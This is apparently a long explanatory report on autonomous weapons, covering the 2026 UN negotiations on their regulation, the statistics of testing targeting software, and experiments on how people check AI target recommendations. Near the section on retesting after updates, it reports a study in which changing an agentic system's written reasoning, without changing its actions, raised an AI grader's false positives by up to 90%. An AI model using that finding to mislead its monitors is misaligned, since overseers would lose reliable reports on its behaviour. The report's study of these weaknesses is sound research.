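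The draft's cap on engagements goes further than the US directive, which requires limits on time and area. But the draft contains no figures, so an army could meet the requirement by setting limits of ten hours, a whole province and twenty strikes.

The July draft kept these four restrictions, which Human Rights Watch urged states to preserve. It dropped a further recommendation from December, to use autonomous weapons only against "military objects". The account Human Rights Watch published after the adoption does not list the four restrictions among the September cuts. In den Bosch also told diplomats that the report still specified how people exercise control and judgement. The restrictions appear to have survived in some form, though only as recommendations.

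The December draft recommends that forces be able to switch a weapon off "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a loitering weapon that destroys itself after an hour would comply even if nobody could stop it during that hour. The supervisor of the weapon in the valley need not have had even the four seconds in the earlier example. The July version, as Human Rights Watch summarises it, also called for an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. China goes further in its own statements, saying that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

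The December draft also recommended that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. A weapon could not, for example, add a new kind of vehicle to its targets on its own mid-operation. Turkey said it understood the later version to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, including for "self-protection and navigation". Navigation raises little concern, but self-protection could include firing at whoever launched a missile as well as evading the missile.

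In December, a clause on manufacture and transfer required states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, apart from a minimum number kept for training and countermeasures. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the clause. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal but accepted the draft as a compromise.

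### Whether a person must assess the law

The December draft recommends a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The clause does not specify when the person must make this assessment or whether it must concern a particular target.

According to Sari, the June 2026 version could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment, without necessarily performing all of it, or that only people may make legal determinations. He rejects the second reading because attackers have to verify the specific object they are about to hit, which nobody can do before the weapon has found it. If only a person could make that check, he argues, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, and it would make no sense for the text to ban some and regulate others.

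This is a difficulty for the Red Cross, which says people cannot delegate legal determinations but would permit some autonomous weapons. The Red Cross can reply that a commander assesses the attack as a whole. If intelligence shows that only rocket launchers use the road, and the weapon will search it for ten minutes, a person can make a sound legal judgement without seeing each vehicle. This argument is weaker when the area is larger and the traffic more varied.

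Sari would let a machine take over part of the verification only if its operator can predict how it will perform and account afterwards for what it did. He relies on a clause in the June text that required the weapon's critical functions to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". States deleted those requirements less than two weeks after his article appeared.

### The cuts of the final day

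US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation that IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises. The cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The Post reported that the two delegations removed a reference to ethical considerations, the requirement for weapons to operate predictably and reliably, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

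Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted text independently supports most of this. It reports that the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, ethical considerations, explainability, traceability, or design and development. It also reports that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law more broadly. That change reduces the role of human rights law, which would matter if a police force acquired these weapons.

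Neither the December draft nor the later versions that Sari and Human Rights Watch describe required a person to check every target that software had picked, so it would be wrong to conclude that states agreed to such a check and then abandoned it. The nearest provision was the human assessment of legal obligations. On 3 September, in den Bosch was still trying to save what was apparently this clause. He split it in two so that the part everyone could accept stood alone, and kept the remainder because many delegations considered it essential. In its claim about human review, the Post may have meant that the remainder disappeared overnight, but Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions and reports that the adopted text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law.

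The requirements for predictability and the rest were not in the December draft, although it recommended realistic testing and training. They were in the text by June, and the ICRC called them essential in August. By deleting them, states largely returned to where they had been nine months earlier. The reference to ethical considerations was already in the December draft, so deleting it leaves the final report weaker than that draft.

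In the case of the lorry in the valley, a predictability requirement might have led the army to find out in advance how the software reacted to pipes. Traceability and explainability could have helped investigators learn afterwards whether the pipes had raised the score. The remaining requirement, as den Bosch summarises it, is that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The December draft would have required states to ensure that people did understand its capabilities and limitations. Den Bosch softened the verb on 3 September because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could arguably satisfy the new version by writing a good manual, even if the commander never read it.

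On 3 September the United States had described its concerns as technical. It wanted the report to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not law. In den Bosch accepted that some delegations did not regard terms such as "explainable" as having an agreed meaning in IHL. That is a fair objection to presenting them as existing duties, but the report could have kept them as recommendations. Under the Pentagon's own AI principles, its systems should already be "traceable" and "reliable", so the United States seems to have objected to accepting these words internationally.

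The day before the cuts, Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil considered further dilution "untenable". Neither country then blocked the weaker version, presumably because the alternative was to end three years of work without an agreed text.

### Investigating incidents

The December draft contains one duty that applies after a strike. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to take appropriate action. This wording is stronger than the "should" used for the limits on time and area. It is also stronger than the US directive, which does not explicitly require an investigation of an unintended engagement.

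It still leaves gaps. The mechanisms are internal, so the force that carried out the strike would investigate itself, and it would not have to publish anything or tell the victim's family. The duty also applies only when there may have been a violation. If the commander in the valley reasonably believed that only launchers used the road, the army might classify the driver's death as a lawful mistake and stop investigating, even though weapons over the next valley could be running the same faulty software.

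In the revision of 3 September, in den Bosch shortened what appears to be this provision. He said it now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", and that he had adjusted the text to reflect states' differing obligations. When he presented the final report, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but did not single out investigations. None of the accounts of the adopted text describes a duty to report incidents to other states, so another army using the same imported weapon might never learn of the fault.

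### Turkey's reservation

States reached consensus on the wording but not on its effect. A few hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control throughout a weapon's use.

Turkey also said it would read the parts of the report that use "must" as describing obligations each state already has. For Turkey, these do not include the obligations in Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. It added that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging the rules as customary law. Courts look for customary law in what states do and what they believe the law requires, so a report that 128 states had adopted might otherwise have served as evidence that Turkey believed the rules were legally binding.

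A report of this kind creates no treaty obligations, so Turkey was describing its legal position more than avoiding any obligation. Turkey also said the group's work should not form the basis for a legally binding instrument, though dozens of other governments wanted to use it for that purpose. By that week, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

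### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a starting point but wanted two additions before it became a treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase comes from the definition of anti-personnel mines in existing treaties. An autonomous weapon could still attack a crewed tank, because the weapon's target profile would represent the tank.

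The ICRC's main reason for banning these weapons is the difficulty of recognising wounded and surrendering fighters. Its August paper adds two more reasons. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. A ban could not stop a criminal from building one, but it could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles that armed groups and criminals could get them from.

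The second addition would have protected the families on the returning bus but not the lorry driver. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so its target profile was permissible, but the software mistook the lorry for one. The restriction reduces mistakes about an object's changing status, while reducing recognition mistakes still depends on testing and on limits to where the weapon searches.

It would also affect some wars more than others. A regular army has tanks and radars that an opponent's autonomous weapons could attack. Insurgents often move in ordinary pickup trucks, which those weapons would not be allowed to attack. A government fighting an insurgency might see this as a rule that disarms only its own side. But civilians drive the same trucks, so a mistaken target profile could kill the most people in these wars.

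The December draft had gone part of the way by recommending that the weapons be used only against "military objects". The ICRC wants that restriction restored, though adding "by nature" would make it much clearer. None of the three texts banned weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch also wanted such a ban but was willing to leave it for the negotiations, so the campaign's priority in September was to get those negotiations started.

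### The November decision

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The experts had recommended that the conference endorse their text and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria had already argued that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing and that states needed to negotiate a protocol, a new binding agreement attached to the convention.

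Support had grown quickly. In a joint statement read out by Brazil in September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a state can want a treaty without accepting that particular text, but support clearly grew.

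The conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The expert group will instead continue drafting an instrument until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

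The group works by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028. Supporters of a treaty kept the agreed text and a forum that includes the major military powers, but they will miss the 2026 deadline for a binding instrument that the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for in 2023. Under the new schedule, treaty negotiations may not have begun when the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command starts operating in October 2027.

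The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, has been more favourable. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to set up further consultations in New York. The United States voted for both resolutions but against the 2025 resolution, which still received more than 150 votes. These resolutions are not binding, and some governments that voted for consultations might not sign a treaty.

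### Whether a treaty would help

Russia argued against new rules in September 2026. It told diplomats that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war.

The United States has made the argument about accuracy in more detail. In a working paper published by the CCW GGE (2019), it described an operator who identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile at it. Autonomous functions can help the missile hit that target more accurately and reliably. A badly written treaty might prohibit such functions and leave armies with cruder weapons. But this is a rather easy case, because a person has chosen the target and the definition that states adopted in September would probably exclude the missile. The example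 gives less support to weapons that find their own targets.

A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval. A government that complied might worry that its enemies were not complying. The main rules of international humanitarian law are also hard to verify, since no inspector watches commanders weigh civilian harm, but states still find them worth having.

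Supporters of a treaty argue that states disagree about what existing law requires. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Under present law, one state can decide that a person must be able to stop every strike, another can decide that a person launching the weapon is enough, and both can say they are complying with IHL. A treaty could set common limits, or at least establish that the number of engagements must be limited. The dispute over the September report supports this argument. If existing law clearly required predictable weapons, states that rely on existing law should have had little trouble accepting the word.

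Bangladesh's delegate gave a less idealistic reason, saying that arms control "is rarely an act of goodwill" and that states restrict weapons when this serves their security better than keeping them. By this reasoning, the major powers may accept restrictions once their rivals, or armed groups, have enough autonomous weapons to threaten them. The CCW's parties have acted early in the past, banning blinding laser weapons in 1995 before armies had put them into general use. But many generals now expect autonomous drones to win wars, which few expected of blinding lasers.

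The remaining option is to negotiate without the states that object. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the CCW after it produced only restrictions, and concluded their own treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, moved to withdraw because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves. Russia says discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive. A treaty without the objecting states could still bind many of the countries that buy these weapons and give manufacturers a reason to build in an abort link or a cap on engagements, but it would do little to protect people from weapons used by states that refused to sign.

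## What testing can show before a weapon's first use

Diplomats deleted the word "predictable" from the UN report in September 2026, but an army that buys an autonomous weapon still has to find out how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing. Lawyers need an estimate for their review, and commanders need one before they release the weapon near a road that civilians use. Until the weapon has been used in combat, most of the evidence has to come from tests.

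### Verification, validation and operational testing

Engineers verify a weapon by checking that it meets its specification. They validate it by checking that a weapon built to that specification would do what its users need. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage.

The weapon that mistook water pipes for launch tubes in the earlier example could easily pass verification. If its specification required it to recognise 95% of rocket launchers and to stop searching after an hour, engineers could confirm both without testing it on a load of pipes. Validation might uncover the problem if someone who knew the valley asked what else on its roads looked like a launcher. Operational testing is the most likely to reveal that road dust degrades the camera's images or that tired operators misread the display.

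Developers can tune software that learns from examples to do well on any test they have seen, so the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to withhold one set of data from them. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include situations unlike those in training. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of proposed testing standards, says that armies have few chances to photograph enemy equipment and may have to add synthetic images. A test that uses such images partly measures how well the software recognises the army's own idea of what an enemy launcher looks like.

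### How many error-free trials are enough

Suppose that a weapon makes a mistake in a proportion *p* of trials and that the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of an error in the next. The chance of no error in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need enough trials that a weapon with an error rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all without a mistake:

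(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small error rates the denominator is close to −*p*, so testers need about 3/*p* trials. To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,750 trials to make the same claim.

"95% confidence" means that a bad weapon would rarely pass the test, not that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If an army tested 20 designs that all had an error rate of one in 1,000, about one would get through 3,000 trials without an error. Shorter tests are much easier to pass. For example, a weapon that errs 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 50 trials without an error.

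Each trial must also give the weapon a chance to make the mistake being measured. To learn how often the software mistakes an ordinary lorry for a launcher, testers have to show it ordinary lorries; three thousand correct hits on launchers do not measure this. Even then, testers learn only the error rate per lorry. The share of strikes that go wrong also depends on how many lorries and launchers the weapon encounters in use.

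Developers of driverless cars face a harder version of this problem, because fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that cars might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. In comparison, 3,000 trials is manageable for a targeting system. An army could fly the sensors over a busy motorway without a warhead and record which lorries the weapon would have attacked.

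Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues combine this evidence with a record of failure-free operation and make pessimistic assumptions about what remains unknown. For example, engineers might have good reason to be 90% sure that a weapon's error rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is just above one in 1,000, because an unacceptable error rate is hardest to detect when it is only slightly too high. After about 750 error-free trials, the engineers could be 95% sure that the rate was below one in 1,000.

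Most of that saving comes from the initial 90% figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests basing such a figure on the long-term records of similar systems, but few autonomous weapons have such a record. A reliability researcher in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends the simple count as a best-case check, because a developer's claim is overoptimistic if there are too few trials to support it even assuming nothing changes between testing and use.

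### Changed conditions and deceived sensors

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 lorries without an error, but sees only 30 of them through heavy dust. For dusty conditions alone, the testers can rule out only error rates above about 10% (3/30). If half the lorries it meets in combat are in dust, its overall error rate could be as high as 5%, fifty times the 0.1% bound from the full test. Drug researchers make the same kind of calculation for side effects in particular age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The test sets no bound for conditions it did not include.

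No test can include every condition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, bystanders and enemy action could easily number in the billions or trillions. Troops also find new uses for weapons. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed for static targets such as buildings and crews later used against moving vehicles.

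Simulators can cover far more cases than a test range, but they reproduce their builders' assumptions. If the simulated dust is too thin, every run will contain the same mistake. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. That should be better than each programme building its own, although an error in a common tool could distort the tests of many weapons at once.

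Testers can also look systematically for situations that are missing from the plan. In a method called system-theoretic process analysis, analysts list the commands that people and software can give. They then ask when it would be dangerous to give each command, omit it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. For an abort command, they would consider a case in which a supervisor sends it just after the link has dropped.

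The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks but before the flight test. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The method doesn't produce an error rate, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' expertise, but it could well have led them to include a lorry full of pipes as a test case.

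Deception is a more basic problem for the statistics. An error rate of one in 1,000 from testing holds in combat only if the weapon meets confusing objects by chance, but an enemy will look for such objects and supply them deliberately. If a plywood launcher fools the sensors every time, an enemy can park several in a village and draw a strike with each one, however low the error rate was in testing.

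The Department of Defense manual requires tests against evasion, in which someone tries to deceive the software, and against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that developers use to build or test it. Such tests can find weaknesses that developers can fix. But if testers try 3,000 tricks and none works, an enemy's next trick may still have at least a one in 1,000 chance of working, because the enemy may think of something the testers did not.

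### One fault in every copy

Testers may also have less evidence than they think. Suppose that 30 lorries each drive past the weapon 100 times. If the software always gives the same answer for the same lorry, those 3,000 passes amount to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. In practice the light and the viewing angle vary, so the passes are worth somewhere between 30 and 3,000 independent trials, but it is hard to know how many. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out the least confidence that an assessor should have after a given number of such tests. Its examples are safety systems in nuclear power plants and driverless cars.

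Errors that are not independent become more dangerous once the weapon is in service. Every copy runs the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in all the others that meet the same situation, which is called a shared failure.

Suppose 50 weapons each encounter a lorry carrying a new kind of cargo, which the software has a 2% chance of mistaking for launch tubes. If the weapons erred independently, there would be one wrongful strike on average and almost never more than five. If all copies of the software reacted identically, there would be a 98% chance of no wrongful strikes and a 2% chance of 50. The average is one in both cases, so an army cannot tell from the error rate alone which situation it is in.

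Human crews can share a mistake too, for instance when they all receive the same bad intelligence. But 50 gunners looking at an unfamiliar cargo will probably not all misread it in the same way, and one of them may radio the others. Using a second copy of the software to check the first adds little protection, since it will probably make the same mistake. Because the software is identical, though, engineers can apply one fix to every weapon they can reach.

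### The harm done before anyone notices

The damage from a shared fault depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose an army's autonomous weapons carry out 200 engagements a day, 2% of these hit the wrong target, and five days pass before anyone notices the fault and stops using the weapons. The expected number of wrongful engagements is 200 × 0.02 × 5, or 20. The death toll could be higher, because one engagement can kill several people.

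Limits on how the army uses the weapons reduce that figure even if nobody yet knows about the fault:

- If the weapons must stop after 250 engagements until staff have examined the results, the expected number of wrongful engagements is five.
- If permission to use them expires after one day, it is four.
- If commanders confine them to an area that contains a quarter of the targets, there are 50 engagements a day, and it is again five over the five days.

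These limits cap the loss only if the review at the end can detect the fault. If staff renew permission every morning without looking at the results, the total still reaches 20 by the fifth day. The limit on engagements also has to apply to the combined total for all weapons with the same software, because an army that launches 1,000 weapons and allows each one three engagements has allowed 3,000.

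How quickly staff could notice wrongful strikes depends on how many they can recognise from the footage. If they could recognise every one, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within about 150 engagements, which is less than a day's worth. If they could recognise only one in ten, they would need about 1,500 engagements, or seven and a half days, for the same chance. By then the expected number of wrongful strikes would be 30. Better damage assessment could therefore save more lives than a modest improvement in the software's accuracy.

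Engineers can also verify some limits much more conclusively than they can verify target recognition. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, recommend mathematical proof for well-defined boundaries, because a general mission goal is too vague to prove anything about. A counter that blocks a fourth shot is simple enough to prove correct, but the instruction "attack only rocket launchers" is not. A boundary on a map is less dependable than a counter or a clock because it relies on navigation, which an enemy may jam.

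### Testing again after an update

When developers retrain the software, the earlier trials no longer apply directly. An army that updated its weapons every two weeks and ran 3,000 new trials each time would need 78,000 trials a year. It could run most of these on stored images but not on a live range.

Differential testing is a cheaper approach in which testers give the old and new versions of the software the same inputs and examine the cases where the outputs differ. This can quickly reveal that an update has made the software worse at recognising, for example, lorries in snow, but it won't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

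The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests once a system is in service. Testers must help detect changes in the incoming data promptly, since these could mean that the enemy has changed its camouflage or that the army has moved to a new region. They must also support a return to an earlier version if the current one causes problems. Reverting is a quick remedy for a fault that an update introduced, but it does not help when the fault was there from the start.

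Some systems that pass a test may later act differently even though nobody has changed their code. Richard and colleagues studied agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may remember earlier tasks. What it remembers can alter its behaviour. Its errors can also compound, because each step affects the next.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until suitable test methods mature.

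Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. They think testers might support narrower claims, such as showing that a system is reliable in one role under stated conditions, or measuring how much its behaviour varies when it repeats a task from the same starting memory. The review also covers proposals to have one AI model grade another. It reports an experiment in which changing a system's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grader's false positives by up to 90%.

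The review relies on public documents and includes no new experiments. It also excludes conventional image recognition, so it applies more directly to software that advises commanders than to the weapon in the valley. But it proposes that test evidence should have expiry conditions and that a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, which would suit both the software and the weapon. A weapon's approval might lapse after three months, or as soon as the enemy starts using a new vehicle.

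### The evidence for existing weapons and crews

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that armies have never had complete evidence about what they send into combat. No army requires a new gunner to identify 3,000 civilian lorries without a mistake. The M16 rifle had deadly malfunctions in the field, and the Sergeant York air-defence gun was an embarrassing failure. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the government watchdog group POGO, says Congress responded to such cases in 1983 by creating an independent test office in the Pentagon. The Pentagon also acknowledges in its guidebook that incomplete test coverage is not unique to autonomous systems.

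This is a good argument against demanding near-certainty only from autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for testing them no more than other weapons. With a conventional weapon, as the Department of Defense guidebook points out, the operator observes the conditions and adjusts. A gunner who sees something the testers didn't foresee can hold fire. An autonomous weapon operates without that check, so its tests must also cover the situations that armies previously left to the gunner's judgement.

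Armies deal with incomplete evidence about people by qualifying them for particular tasks, and the Department of Defense guidebook proposes doing the same for autonomous systems. A weapon might first qualify to attack radars on warships, then vehicles on land only after further tests. This seems better than banning every weapon that has not passed an enormous test or accepting whatever evidence exists when a war begins.

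Testing requires people to run it and check the results, however, and the Pentagon has reduced their number. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the independent test office in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The test office also dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list, according to POGO.

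*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the test office removed all its public reports from its website in August 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing information about weapons' safety and effectiveness is one of the office's most important functions. Without those reports, outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether the Pentagon approved a weapon after 3,000 independent trials or after 30.

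## What experiments show about people who check machine recommendations

If tests leave doubts about targeting software, an army can have a person check each proposed target before an attack. The value of this safeguard depends on how many of the software's mistakes the person notices. Researchers have studied this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it.

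People who check machine recommendations can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it despite good evidence that it is reliable.

### How many errors survive approval

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the 100 errors, they still approve 50 wrong targets. More generally, if the software proposes *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong targets they approve is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). With 10% of proposals wrong, this gives:

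| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved, 1,000 proposals | Wrong targets approved, 5,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 375 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 |
| 95% | 5 | 25 |

If reviewers catch half of 100 wrong proposals, they approve the other 50. If the number of proposals then rises fivefold and the same share are wrong, reviewers must catch 90% of the errors to keep wrong approvals at 50. The error rate is invented, but the volume is realistic. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces, helped by AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran.

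In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If a tenth of the targets were wrong and reviewers caught half of the errors, they would approve five wrong targets a year from the human-led process and more than 900 from the AI system. To reduce the AI system's figure to five, they would have to catch 99.7% of its errors.

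Reviewers would also have less time for each target. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Ten reviewers who split those targets and worked one shift each would have less than five minutes per target.

### Following wrong advice

In the early 2000s the engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain studied a planned version of the Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. In an experiment described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, they trained 64 students for about an hour and a half and asked them to choose a missile for a target that had just appeared. The students worked from a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to decide. Each made one decision with symbols ranking the computer's three suggestions and one without them. For half of the students, the scenario with symbols included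 intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made the computer's top choice wrong.

The students decided much faster with the symbols, whether or not the recommendation was correct. Overall, their accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the symbols. But among the decisions made with symbols, significantly more were wrong when the recommendation was wrong (*p* = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect, and one such decision per student is weak evidence. Still, the students knew something the computer did not, and a human check ought to help in that situation.

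A much larger effect appeared in two simulations of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

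The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment still reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the online experiment did so 67.3% of the time. In those cases accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, the latter below chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

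Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their memory, and those who took part online rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They also never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Soldiers who never learn what they hit would have similar difficulty judging whether a machine's recommendations are reliable.

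The largest of these experiments tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

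People with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These percentages include recommendations that agreed with the person's first answer. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so people with a moderate background probably changed their answer in roughly half of the disagreements. Some of those changes corrected a mistake, so the percentages measure reliance on AI more than automation bias.

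The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than the rise, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

### Cadets and soldiers

Military participants have been more resistant to wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

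Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer, and the statistical adjustment for practice scores may not fully account for this gap in scores.

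Even the cadets would approve more than 8.3% of the AI's errors, because wrong advice sometimes matches a mistake the reviewer has already made, leaving no disagreement to resolve. If the cadets did as well in the main task as in practice, they would independently make the same mistake on 23 of every 100 aircraft that the AI got wrong, and they would switch to the wrong answer on about eight more. They would therefore approve roughly 31 of the 100 errors. About three-quarters of those would involve no automation bias, so eliminating the bias would not prevent them.

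This estimate may be optimistic because the practice rounds had no time limit and the AI's errors in the experiment were random. In the field, the features that lead the software to mistake a lorry full of pipes for a rocket launcher may also mislead the reviewer.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system in real use. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), they report aversion to the AI instead of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

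The paper is the most relevant evidence so far on how soldiers treat targeting software, but comparing approval rates for officers' and the AI's recommendations does not show how many wrong targets people catch. Suppose participants approved 80% of the strikes that officers recommended and 70% of those that the AI recommended, when only half in each group deserved approval. They would be more sceptical of the AI and still approve too many of its targets. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), summarising the paper's tables, adds that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Scepticism about software would not correct that bias.

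People also express scepticism about machine advice on ethics. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers on military dilemmas, quotes one participant who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants who received the robot's advice described following it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts, and people may not notice how far advice has swayed them.

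### Time, evidence and explanations

Time pressure probably makes checking worse, though these experiments do not isolate its effect. In the aircraft task, people changed their answers after AI advice more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points. They had seven seconds instead of ten in the harder rounds, but one of the aircraft's features was also completely hidden, and these rounds always came after the easier ones.

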